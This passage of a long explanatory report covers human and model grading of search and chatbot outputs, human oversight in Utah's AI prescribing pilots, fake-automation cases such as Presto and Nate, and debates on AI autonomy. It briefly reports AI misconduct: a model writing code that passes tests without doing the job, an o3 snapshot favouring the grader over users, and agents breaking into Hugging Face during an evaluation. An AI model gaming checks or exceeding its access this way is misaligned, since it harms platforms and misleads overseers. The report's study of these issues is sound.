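| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | Hours to days |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | 1 | Hours |
| Language model (GPT-4) | +28% | 1/20 | Minutes to hours |

The model was slightly more accurate than Microsoft's employees at 1/160 of the cost. When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking model on the new grades and changed nothing else, the relevance of Bing's results improved about as much as it normally did in six months. Microsoft reported these figures about its own workforce, and the model used the best prompt from a series of private experiments. A company with better-trained raters might find a smaller gap.

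The choice of prompt made a large difference. Thomas and colleagues tried 32 prompts in a separate test on 3,000 query-document pairs from a public collection. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Having the model score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall grade helped most. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater made its grades slightly worse.

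The researchers then wrote 42 rewordings of the prompt with the highest kappa, and kappa still varied from 0.50 to 0.72. They saw no obvious reason why one wording worked better than another. A developer therefore can't choose a good prompt just by reading it, and needs trustworthy human grades to test it against.

### Model graders in production, 2025–2026

Pinterest uses a model to check whether proposed changes make its search results less relevant. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on about 800,000 human grades. On results from live experiments, it gave exactly the same grade as a person 82.9% of the time, which is comparable to the agreement between two people. The cost per grade fell from 10 cents to 0.002 cents, and the wait fell from two days to two hours.

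The low price let Pinterest grade results for many more searches and choose a better mix of them. With human grades, its experiments could not reliably detect changes in relevance smaller than about 1.3% to 1.5%, but they can now detect changes of 0.25%. Most of the improvement came from the better mix of searches, so Pinterest benefited even though the individual grades were probably no better than a person's.

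The grader was trained mostly on English and did worse in other languages. The rank correlation between its scores for searches and people's scores was 0.53 in the United States but only 0.36 to 0.43 in Germany, Brazil and France.

Apple went further and used model-made grades to train the App Store's ranking model. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on human grades scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a model ten times larger without that fine-tuning scored 0.38. The small model then graded millions of search-app pairs.

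In a worldwide test, the ranking model trained with these extra grades raised the share of search sessions that led to a download by 0.24%. The improvement was largest for rare searches, where Apple has few clicks to learn from. Because the test measured users' downloads, it's good evidence that the ranking model learned something useful from the grades, not just how to score well with the grader. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) reports a similar success in a three-week test on a shopping site's live searches.

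### The circularity objection

Ian Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, an annual comparison of search systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues that grading a document and retrieving it are the same problem, because both require predicting whether the document is relevant. Using a model to grade a search system therefore measures how closely the two predictors agree.

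If the grader wrongly labels a useful page irrelevant, a search system that correctly ranks the page first scores lower than one that makes the grader's mistake and ranks it low. A system that reproduces the grader's labels exactly gets the highest possible score, so the grader limits the quality that anyone can measure.

Soboroff ran into an extreme version of this problem in a 2001 experiment that took random documents from the competing systems' results and treated them as the relevant ones. The best systems came out looking like the worst. The random choice in effect favored documents that many systems had found. The best systems had succeeded partly by finding documents that the others had missed, and they got little credit for those.

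Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), working at Google DeepMind, looked for the same effect in modern models in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They built a "perfect" ranking by sorting documents according to human grades, then compared it with rankings made by language models. On one set of searches, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 by the human grades, and a ranking made by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro did the grading, the Flash ranking scored higher than the perfect one, 0.947 to 0.864.

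The reversal shows that two models can agree with each other far more than either agrees with trained assessors. It doesn't prove that people were right in every disagreement, because the researchers built the perfect ranking from human grades, which guaranteed that it would win under those grades. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models into graders and found a more specific bias. The models tended to favor their own rankings most, followed by those of models from the same family.

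The sharpest dispute is over TREC's 2024 results. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared human grades with those from UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's grader. Both sets of grades ranked 77 entries from 19 teams in much the same order, and the researchers concluded that the automatic grades could replace manual ones for comparing whole systems.

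Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs of systems that the two sets of grades put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 for the whole field but much lower among the leaders. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them.

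| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five after reordering, tau was −0.40, so UMBRELA's grades and people's grades ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 by people's. One real entry, which a team had built to exploit automatic grading, came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by people's.

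Some of the disagreement at the top arises because people had graded only 27 queries and the good systems are close together, so even two groups of people would agree less about their order. The inflated scores are stronger evidence that the grades can badly mislead once developers use the grader inside the system. Reordering with UMBRELA also improved the systems by people's grades, which gives developers a reason to use it for ranking, even though it is then no longer a good test of those systems.

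### Replies to the objection

Soboroff asks why a company wouldn't use a model as its search engine if the model grades so well. One answer, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised as a possibility, is that the grader could be too expensive to use for retrieval. Dash uses a large model for grading and a smaller one for search, so the large model's grades can still improve the smaller one. This answer will weaken as computing gets cheaper, and it already fails where a search engine can afford to have the large model reorder a few top results.

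A grader may also have better information than the system it grades. Dash's grader can look up company jargon, and Pinterest's was trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgments. Soboroff accepts that a better-informed grader can be valid, and that model-generated grades may be useful as noisy training data, which is how Apple and Dropbox use them.

Another reply is that many of a grader's errors cancel out. Model graders are often too generous, as Balog and colleagues found. Suppose that two versions of a search engine have true quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and that the grader overrates them by $b_A$ and $b_B$. The measured difference is

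$$(q_A + b_A) - (q_B + b_B) = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If the grader is equally generous to both versions, the last term is zero and the comparison is fair. At Pinterest, the model's US scores were 0.021 too high on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the average error in the difference between two versions was 0.000. Circularity arises when $b_A$ and $b_B$ differ because one version resembles the grader. Pinterest seems to have taken this risk seriously. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* that the company still used human grades for experiments that changed its relevance ranking model, to avoid potential bias.

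Human grades also set a ceiling, as Soboroff acknowledges. Bing's results suggest that a well-chosen model can predict what searchers want better than raters do, so insisting on raters could lower the ceiling. But Microsoft could establish this only by asking searchers. The objection is therefore strong when a model is the only judge of similar models, but much weaker when the model grades in bulk and searchers or live tests provide a separate check.

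### AI feedback and automatic checks for chatbots

The comparisons that train a chatbot's reward model can also come from another model. Anthropic published the best-known version of this method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. A model receives a written principle, a prompt and two replies, and judges which reply fits the principle better. If it gives the first reply a probability of 0.8, training can treat this much like 80 of 100 raters choosing that reply. In Anthropic's original experiments, the model judged which replies were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful.

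Using a model to rate replies against written principles lets a developer apply one standard to far more replies than people could read. But where the principles are vague, the model has to interpret them without clear guidance, and it may approve a false statement if it makes the same error itself. Its ratings can't establish whether a reply comforted a grieving user. If people disagree about a moral question because their values differ, the model's rating doesn't settle which values the chatbot should reflect.

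For some tasks, developers can check answers with a program instead of relying on a grader's judgment. If a math problem has a known answer, the program can give a reward of 1 when the chatbot's final answer matches and 0 when it doesn't. For code, it can run a set of tests. Flattery doesn't increase the reward, and developers can train the chatbot on millions of problems this way.

These checks cover only what someone thought to test. A chatbot can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or write code that passes the tests without doing the job, as the open model in the reward-seeking study learned to do. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. There is no comparable check for whether a summary kept the important points, a joke is funny or the chatbot should have refused a request.

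Research is also hard to check automatically. If a model graded its own reports above better ones written by people, a company relying on those grades could easily miss the mistake.

The evidence that models favor their own text when grading is mixed. Balog and colleagues cite studies in which models favored text from the same model, but their own grader did not favor web passages that a model had rewritten. Rewriting a passage leaves its content mostly unchanged, however, so this result mainly concerns style. A model that misses an important finding while doing research may well miss it again while grading, and a test of style would not detect that.

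### The plan to automate GlobalLogic's raters

Some raters at GlobalLogic feared that they were training their replacement, and they had some reason for that fear. Internal documents that WIRED saw in 2025 appear to show that the company was using raters' work to train a Google AI system to rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing them.

The documents are evidence of a plan, but they don't establish that the automatic system worked well enough to take over or that it caused the August 2025 dismissals. Experience at Bing and Pinterest makes the plan realistic for simple relevance grades, but Gemini's raters had a harder job because they also checked facts and sources in long replies.

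Managers reportedly told raters to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects. An automatic rater trained on those raters' verdicts could therefore have learned some of Gemini's own mistakes, labeled as human judgment.

### The work that people still do

People decide what a good result is. Amazon's grading prompt, printed in *PRECISE* (2026), instructs the model to count partial matches as relevant, but not products that only go with what the customer wants. In a search for red running shoes, a blue pair would pass and a pack of shoelaces would fail. Another shop might reasonably choose a stricter rule, and grading data would not show which rule was right for its customers.

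People also grade the reference set used to check whether the model follows the rules. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) found that models applied a lower threshold for relevance than people did, and that explicit guidelines narrowed the gap. The reference set needs maintenance as models, prompts and products change. Bing has had to make its set harder over time because better models were scoring too close to full marks to be distinguished.

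Specialized subjects need expert graders. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that a model's grades were adequate for comparing systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not on measures that only count relevant documents among the first ten results. Grading by several experts is still the best standard, according to the study, which suggests a model may be a reasonable substitute when a project can afford only one person.

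Audits can correct a model's scores as well as catch its faults. The basic idea of prediction-powered estimation, the approach that *PRECISE* applies to rankings, is to combine many model grades with a few human ones:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{h}_{\text{audit}} - \bar{m}_{\text{audit}})$$

Suppose a model grades 100,000 results and their average score is 70 out of 100. People also grade a random sample of 500, giving an average of 66, while the model's average for the same sample is 71. The model scores about 5 points too high, so the corrected average for all the results is about 65. A second model would be a poor substitute for the people in this audit. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that check other models' verdicts, concludes that extra layers of checking have limited value because the models share similar biases.

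At Bing, trained assessors regrade a sample of the model's recent work every week, and a team of specialists investigates any change in how often or in what way the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare. When they occur, the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors, so it can't assume that the assessors were right.

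## When does a person answer or review while the service is running?

Bing's assessors check a model's grades after it has produced them. In other services, people step in while a customer is still waiting, or do the work themselves while customers believe it is automated. The four arrangements differ mainly in what prompts a person to get involved and whether that person can still change the answer.

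| Arrangement | What brings a person in | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every answer, or every answer of a certain kind | The answer, before the customer gets it |
| Handover | Low confidence, a sensitive subject or the customer's request | The rest of the conversation |
| Review afterwards | A random sample, a complaint or an automatic flag | Later answers, and sometimes a correction to the old one |
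| Hidden work | Most or all cases, because the software can't finish them | The answer itself, without the customer knowing |

Some services combine several of these. Two medical pilots in Utah use the first three, and the state has published detailed rules for them.

### Approving every answer

The Airbnb support workers whose feedback went into retraining also decided whether to send each drafted reply. In January 2026, an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, started handling Utah patients' requests to renew prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The AI may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

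TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

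Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would hold up about 65 of them. The physicians were clearly doing more than signing whatever the AI recommended. If the AI had sent renewals straight to the pharmacy, those 65 would have gone through. After about three months, Doctronic had analyzed the disagreements reported by then and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk".

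A physician still has to look at every request, so the AI saves less time. The state therefore plans to loosen the rule. Once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in a group of medications, the company can ask the state for permission to let the AI send refills in that group directly to pharmacists.

### Handing the conversation to a person

A handover makes sense when a mistake would cost more than a person's time. If $p$ is the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, $C_{\text{error}}$ the cost of a wrong answer and $C_{\text{person}}$ the cost of having a person reply, a simple rule is to hand over when

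$$(1 - p) \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{person}}$$

This rule assumes the person will answer correctly. Suppose a human reply costs $5. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs the company $50, the chatbot should hand over when its chance of error is above 10%. If a wrong answer about a disputed payment costs $500, the limit falls to 1%. On some subjects a wrong answer costs so much that companies hand over every case, however confident the chatbot is. The rule also depends on a good estimate of $p$, because a chatbot that is wrong but confident won't hand the case over.

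Utah's prescribing pilots have fixed triggers for handing a case to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists signs that a condition is getting worse, a mismatch in the patient's identity or records, and any safety concern. Patients can also ask for a person without giving a reason. The agreements are supposed to ensure that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases, which matters because every handover costs it money.

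Most published figures on customer service come from companies with something to sell. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. That leaves about a third for people, but some of those customers may never have started with the chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how often the chatbot handed a chat to a person. Klarna also reported that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had cut costs at the expense of quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

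Salesforce, which sells AI agents to other companies, reported a much lower rate in early 2025. The agent on its own help site had resolved 84% of 380,000 conversations and passed 2% to a person. The other 14% apparently ended with neither a resolution nor a handover, perhaps because the customer gave up or found the answer elsewhere. A low handover rate can therefore mean that the chatbot is good or that customers have trouble reaching a person. Doctronic's results are more informative than either company's because physicians also judged whether each referral was necessary.

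### Checking answers afterwards

Reviewing a sample of answers takes much less work than approving every one, and it can expose faults that customers don't report. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of review at the software company SAP, where staff were developing a chatbot for questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. They inspected and corrected logs from earlier versions, which supplied about 41,000 real questions for the new version's data. An expert also scored 100 sample answers. The GPT-4 version averaged 4.76 out of 5 for readability but 4.11 for usability, a difference that a reader without the expert's knowledge might well have missed.

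A sample is good at finding common faults and poor at protecting any particular customer. Suppose an AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and three are wrong. If a physician checks a random 10%, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

Over a year with 36 such mistakes, the chance that the physician finds out the AI makes this kind of mistake rises to about 98%, but by then most of the affected patients would have had the wrong medicine for months. Companies can improve the odds by checking risky cases more often, as long as they also check a random sample to catch faults nobody has thought of.

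### How oversight loosens in Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, moves in stages from human approval to human review of a sample. It goes further than Doctronic's pilot because the AI can start a new treatment. Patients answer questions about their medical history and scan their faces with an app. The software scores their acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

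HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage.

| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician stop a bad prescription from going out? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Yes |
| Next 400 | Reviews the prescriptions each week, after the AI has sent them | No |
| After the first 500 | Checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | No |

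The state's rules are stricter than they appear from these numbers. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Reaching the hundredth patient shouldn't be enough to move on. The company must also show that physicians and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and that the AI never missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks or refers a patient. Hard stops cover minors, severe acne and pregnancy, among other things.

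An AI below the 95% agreement threshold can pass a small test by luck. If physicians would agree with an AI 91% of the time in the long run, as they did with Doctronic's renewals, the AI would still have about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases. With several hundred cases, that chance becomes very small. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, which is encouraging but only slightly above the threshold.

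After a serious adverse event or system failure, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. These protections, and the low risk of acne creams, make the later stages easier to defend than they would be for most drugs. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practicing medicine by itself and doubts that it can meet the standards required of humans.

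Every prescription in the pilot carries a physician's name. In the first stage, a physician has approved it. By the third stage, the named physician may never have seen the prescription but is still responsible for it.

### Why a reviewer who approves nearly everything may add little

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer approves 990 of the 1,000. The reviewer rejected only 10, so at least 40 mistakes got through. But if the AI made only 10 mistakes, a reviewer with the same 99% approval rate could have caught them all. We can't tell these situations apart from the approval rate unless we also know how many mistakes the AI made.

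The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the clinicians form their opinions independently, but if they see the AI's recommendation first, some of the agreement may come from deferring to it. The clinicians also judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A physician can notice a missing lab result, but is less likely to notice a symptom that the AI failed to ask about.

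Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them when they needed to act. When the aid missed an event, those students caught it 59% of the time, while students without an aid caught 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

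Experts also follow wrong suggestions, though experience helps. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

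The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, a far higher error rate than a useful medical AI should have. People reviewing a more accurate system in deployment may have good reason to trust it, but they also get less practice at disagreeing with it. Someone who has approved 200 correct prescriptions in a row probably won't read the next one as closely as the first.

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. However, participants liked the most effective designs least, and reviewers who decide first do nearly all the work that the AI was supposed to save. Planting mistakes, like the test questions used to catch careless raters, takes less work and measures how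 often reviewers catch errors, which the approval rate can't show. Someone must remove any planted mistakes that reviewers miss before they reach a customer.

### When staff can read chatbot conversations

People seldom approve a general-purpose chatbot's replies before users see them, but may read some conversations later. As of 2025, the developers' privacy notices and help pages explained when this could happen.

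In its notice for Gemini, Google told users that human reviewers, including contractors, read and annotated some chats to improve its products. Google disconnected these chats from users' accounts before review, but could keep them for up to three years even if users deleted their history. It advised users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

OpenAI allowed authorized staff and contractors to read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users who had asked for support, handle legal matters, and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Anthropic's policy barred employees from reading conversations by default, except when users agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback, or when the company was enforcing its usage rules.

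Some of this review starts with an automatic flag. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. If the team sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may contact the police. The reviewers don't write ChatGPT's replies.

### Work that customers thought was automated

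In 2015, Facebook launched an assistant called M that a small group of users in California could ask to book a restaurant, buy a present or change a flight. Facebook was open about the fact that people trained and supervised M, but users couldn't tell whether a person or the software had handled a particular request. Facebook planned for M to learn from how the workers handled requests and need less help over time, but it didn't improve enough. When Facebook closed the service in January 2018, Wired quoted a source's estimate that M had never automated more than 30% of requests. At that rate, adding a million users would have required many more workers.

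Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, was less open. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that Presto Voice, its product for taking drive-through orders, eliminated "human order taking". *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the version built on Presto's own technology worked. For every order, software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

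Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by the restaurant's employees. If restaurant staff stepped in for five of 100 orders, Presto could report 95% non-intervention even if workers abroad had entered all 100. In December 2023 the company disclosed that, even by this measure, the average for its own technology was 85%.

Presto's executives knew the figures could mislead. One warned in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did recognize speech, but it was much closer to the truth than what investors had heard. Presto had also not made clear that another company, Hi Auto, supplied the technology for all its early units.

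Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again and took its poor financial condition into account. The SEC did not fine the company, according to Perera (2025) in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*.

The case over Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to fill in the checkout forms on any shop's website, is both criminal and civil. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of deceiving investors about this technology (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, according to SC Media's *Founder of e-commerce firm hit with fraud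 charge*. Saniger allegedly told investors that people stepped in only rarely, restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the real rate, and told employees that the rate was a trade secret.

Earlier press reports were less absolute. People familiar with the company estimated that it handled between 60% and 100% of transactions manually in 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. Even the lowest estimate would contradict the claim that manual work was rare.

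The SEC filed a parallel civil complaint. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025) puts the money raised from investors at about $42 million. Saniger faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two fraud charges. There is no known verdict, so the claims about what he did remain allegations.

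## Does human feedback contradict the claim that these systems are autonomous?

Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking while workers abroad were entering the orders. By contrast, nobody picks Google's search results or types ChatGPT's replies while the user waits, but thousands of people have graded, compared and corrected outputs like these. Whether this feedback contradicts a claim of autonomy depends on what the claim is.

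"Autonomous" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and philosophers mostly use it for people who govern themselves by principles they accept. Engineers usually mean something more modest, as when they call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because nobody has to steer it around the room. In arguments about AI, the word can mean at least four things:

- No person acts while the system produces an output (autonomy in operation).
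- The system improves without people supplying judgments, corrections or goals (autonomy in learning).
- The system sets its own aims.
- The system would keep working if people stopped maintaining it.

A system can run without human intervention yet learn nothing and have no aims. A battery-powered wall clock, for example, runs for a year or so with nobody touching it.

### Testing a search engine and a chatbot

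Google Search easily meets the first standard. If each of the 719,326 rater tests in 2023 used 300 searches, raters judged about 216 million that year. At two billion live searches a day, that is roughly one judged search for every 3,400 live ones. The 300 and the two billion are guesses within the loose ranges Google gives ("a few hundred" and "billions"), but the raters' share would be tiny in any case. Google also returned live results without waiting for raters. Ordinary chatbot replies meet the standard too. A customer-service bot meets it only in conversations where no employee approves a draft or takes over.

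Search ranking has little autonomy in how it learns. Google's Instant Glue adjusts results within minutes without help from any employee, but it relies on records of what people click. Each click is a person's judgment, even if that person didn't intend to train the system. Chatbots learn from people's comparisons and rewrites of responses, though they can also learn from problems whose answers a program checks.

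People set the main aims of both products. Google's staff decide what the ranking models should optimize and set yearly targets for the IS score. A chatbot working as an agent, which takes a series of actions to finish a task, chooses its own intermediate steps. For example, it may write a test before repairing a program. But a user gives it the task, and the developer sets its limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants "people in charge and setting the goals" even in a future research lab run by AI, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

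Training can also produce aims that nobody chose. A late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 tended to follow the grader's preferences over users', which its developers did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is good evidence that people do not set all of a system's aims. However, a company could not easily present it as an achievement, since the aim was probably a by-product of training that rewards high scores.

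If every employee and contractor at Google and OpenAI stopped work tonight but the power stayed on, both products would probably work almost as usual tomorrow. Google's crawler would keep finding pages, and its click counts would keep changing. After a while, spammers would find weaknesses that nobody was fixing, and broken servers would pile up. The chatbot's parameters would stay the same, so its knowledge would go out of date. Dai, Teehan and Ren found that such models become much less accurate on news questions within a few years, which gives a rough idea of how quickly this would happen. It therefore makes more sense to ask how long a system would keep working without maintenance than whether it would.

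### The hidden-labor critique

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this kind of work in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They describe an Uber driver who fails an automated identity check because he has shaved off his beard. The software sends his selfie to a worker in India, who compares it with the photo on file and clears him to drive, and his passenger never finds out. Gray and Suri argue that such jobs persist as software improves because each advance creates new tasks that only people can do, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile.

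The identity check is a hidden handover, so it contradicts only the claim that no person acts. The last-mile argument goes further, and the history of Google's raters partly supports it. GlobalLogic's team of super raters grew to almost 2,000 as Google built better chatbots, and developers now pay people to write problems too hard for a model to solve. But the Guardian investigation that Casilli reproduces also reports that layoffs in 2025 cut GlobalLogic's raters, generalists included, to roughly 1,500. Models now do much of the simpler grading of search results that people used to do. New tasks keep appearing, but they don't necessarily go to the same people or employ as many.

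The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" in the 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*. In one scene, a restaurant customer marvels that an app knew his order would be ready early, and the woman at the counter explains that she sent the message herself. The term also covers machines such as self-checkouts, which leave the work to unpaid customers. Search users similarly improve rankings for free. Taylor is mainly concerned with power, because workers who believe a machine is about to replace them are in a weak position to ask for a raise, whether or not the machine works.

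Jathan Sadowski's *Potemkin AI*, an essay from the same year, describes services that companies sell as advanced software although people do the work behind the scenes. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Presto fits the description, and so does Nate if the prosecutors are right. Google Search doesn't, because it would still return results if all the raters stopped working.

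Much of this critique is about how companies treat workers, and it doesn't depend on whether the product is autonomous. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and ended up only checking Gemini's output for violent and sexual material. She told the Guardian that she had received no warning, and she should have had one even if Gemini's replies were all produced automatically. Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute called raters "invisible, essential and expendable".

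### Nelson's argument from dependence

John P. Nelson argues more directly against autonomy in his Scientific American essay. He uses robot bears to illustrate that a model can't distinguish true statements from common ones, so people have to tell it which answers are good. Nelson concludes that ChatGPT can't learn, improve or stay up to date without people, who "will always be needed" for it to keep improving or cover new subjects.

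Nelson supports this with a small test. ChatGPT summarized *The Lord of the Rings* with only a few mistakes but did badly on *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a less famous novel by Ursula K. Le Guin. Nelson infers that the model needs feedback as well as content, but it seems unlikely that raters taught ChatGPT Tolkien's plot. Far more people have written about that plot than about Le Guin's, so Nelson's own premise, that models favor what is common in the text, explains the difference at least as well.

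Nelson was right that people had done a great deal to make ChatGPT's answers usable, and InstructGPT's results show how much difference demonstrations and comparisons made. The word "always" is harder to defend. Nelson expected that a change in medical opinion about salt, for example, would require extensive retraining, but a chatbot with web search can find the new advice the same day, even if it sometimes misreads it. Nelson also maintained that language models can't reliably generate new knowledge, but Claude's mathematical results have made that claim out of date. Mind Matters made a similar claim in 2025, that models "do not improve themselves", which is also hard to defend because some training needs no human grades.

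Nelson concludes that ChatGPT is, "like all technologies, nothing without us". If that is true of all technologies, it can't show that ChatGPT is less autonomous than an elevator, which people call automatic even though mechanics have to inspect it. The facts in the essay are evidence against claims that a chatbot taught itself or could work without people, which some of the excited coverage at the time came close to making.

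### Is a trained chatbot like a trained professional?

One reply to the critics is that a system can be taught by people and still act on its own. A newly qualified doctor has had her work graded for years and may follow guidelines that other people wrote, but she is the one treating her patients, not her examiners. By the same reasoning, raters don't write a chatbot's replies just because they once judged similar ones.

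The comparison with a doctor works for autonomy in operation, but it becomes strained when we ask who can change her. A medical board can suspend her license or publish new guidance, but it has to persuade her that the guidance is right, and she can appeal, refuse or resign. The board also can't restore her to how she was at an earlier date. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's behavior for all its users within days, and one xAI employee's edit changed Grok's replies across X without any need for persuasion.

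Does this power matter when nobody uses it? Political philosophers disagree about a similar question. Some hold that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that this isn't enough, because a slave whose kind master never interferes is still at the master's mercy. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.

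A chatbot that nobody is currently adjusting meets the first standard but not Pettit's. This distinction doesn't settle whether a chatbot can be free in a morally important sense, but it clarifies the comparison with a doctor. The comparison is fair if a company means that its chatbot answers without help, but not if it means that the chatbot is its own master. A developer would have good reason to want to keep control of its chatbot, since OpenAI needed that control to withdraw the flattering update.

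A second reply is that one judgment affects cases no rater has seen, as InstructGPT's handling of other languages showed. But the further a judgment generalizes, the more human influence there is in answers that no person wrote, and a rater's mistakes spread in the same way as good decisions. Generalization therefore supports the claim that the system handles new cases alone, but not the claim that it works independently of human judgment.

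Only the third reply, that some training needs no human grades, directly concerns learning. Even when a program checks the answers, people choose the problems, write the tests and decide that mathematics is worth practicing. This takes much less work per example than comparing two responses, but it still supplies the system with goals. Learning is therefore only partly autonomous, and more so in mathematics and programming than in questions of tone or tact.

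### How much work do agents finish unaided?

How often a person has to step in is an empirical question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates the frequency for the company's own research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The results depend heavily on the kind of work. Some of the categories below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

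| Kind of work | Estimated share completed unaided |
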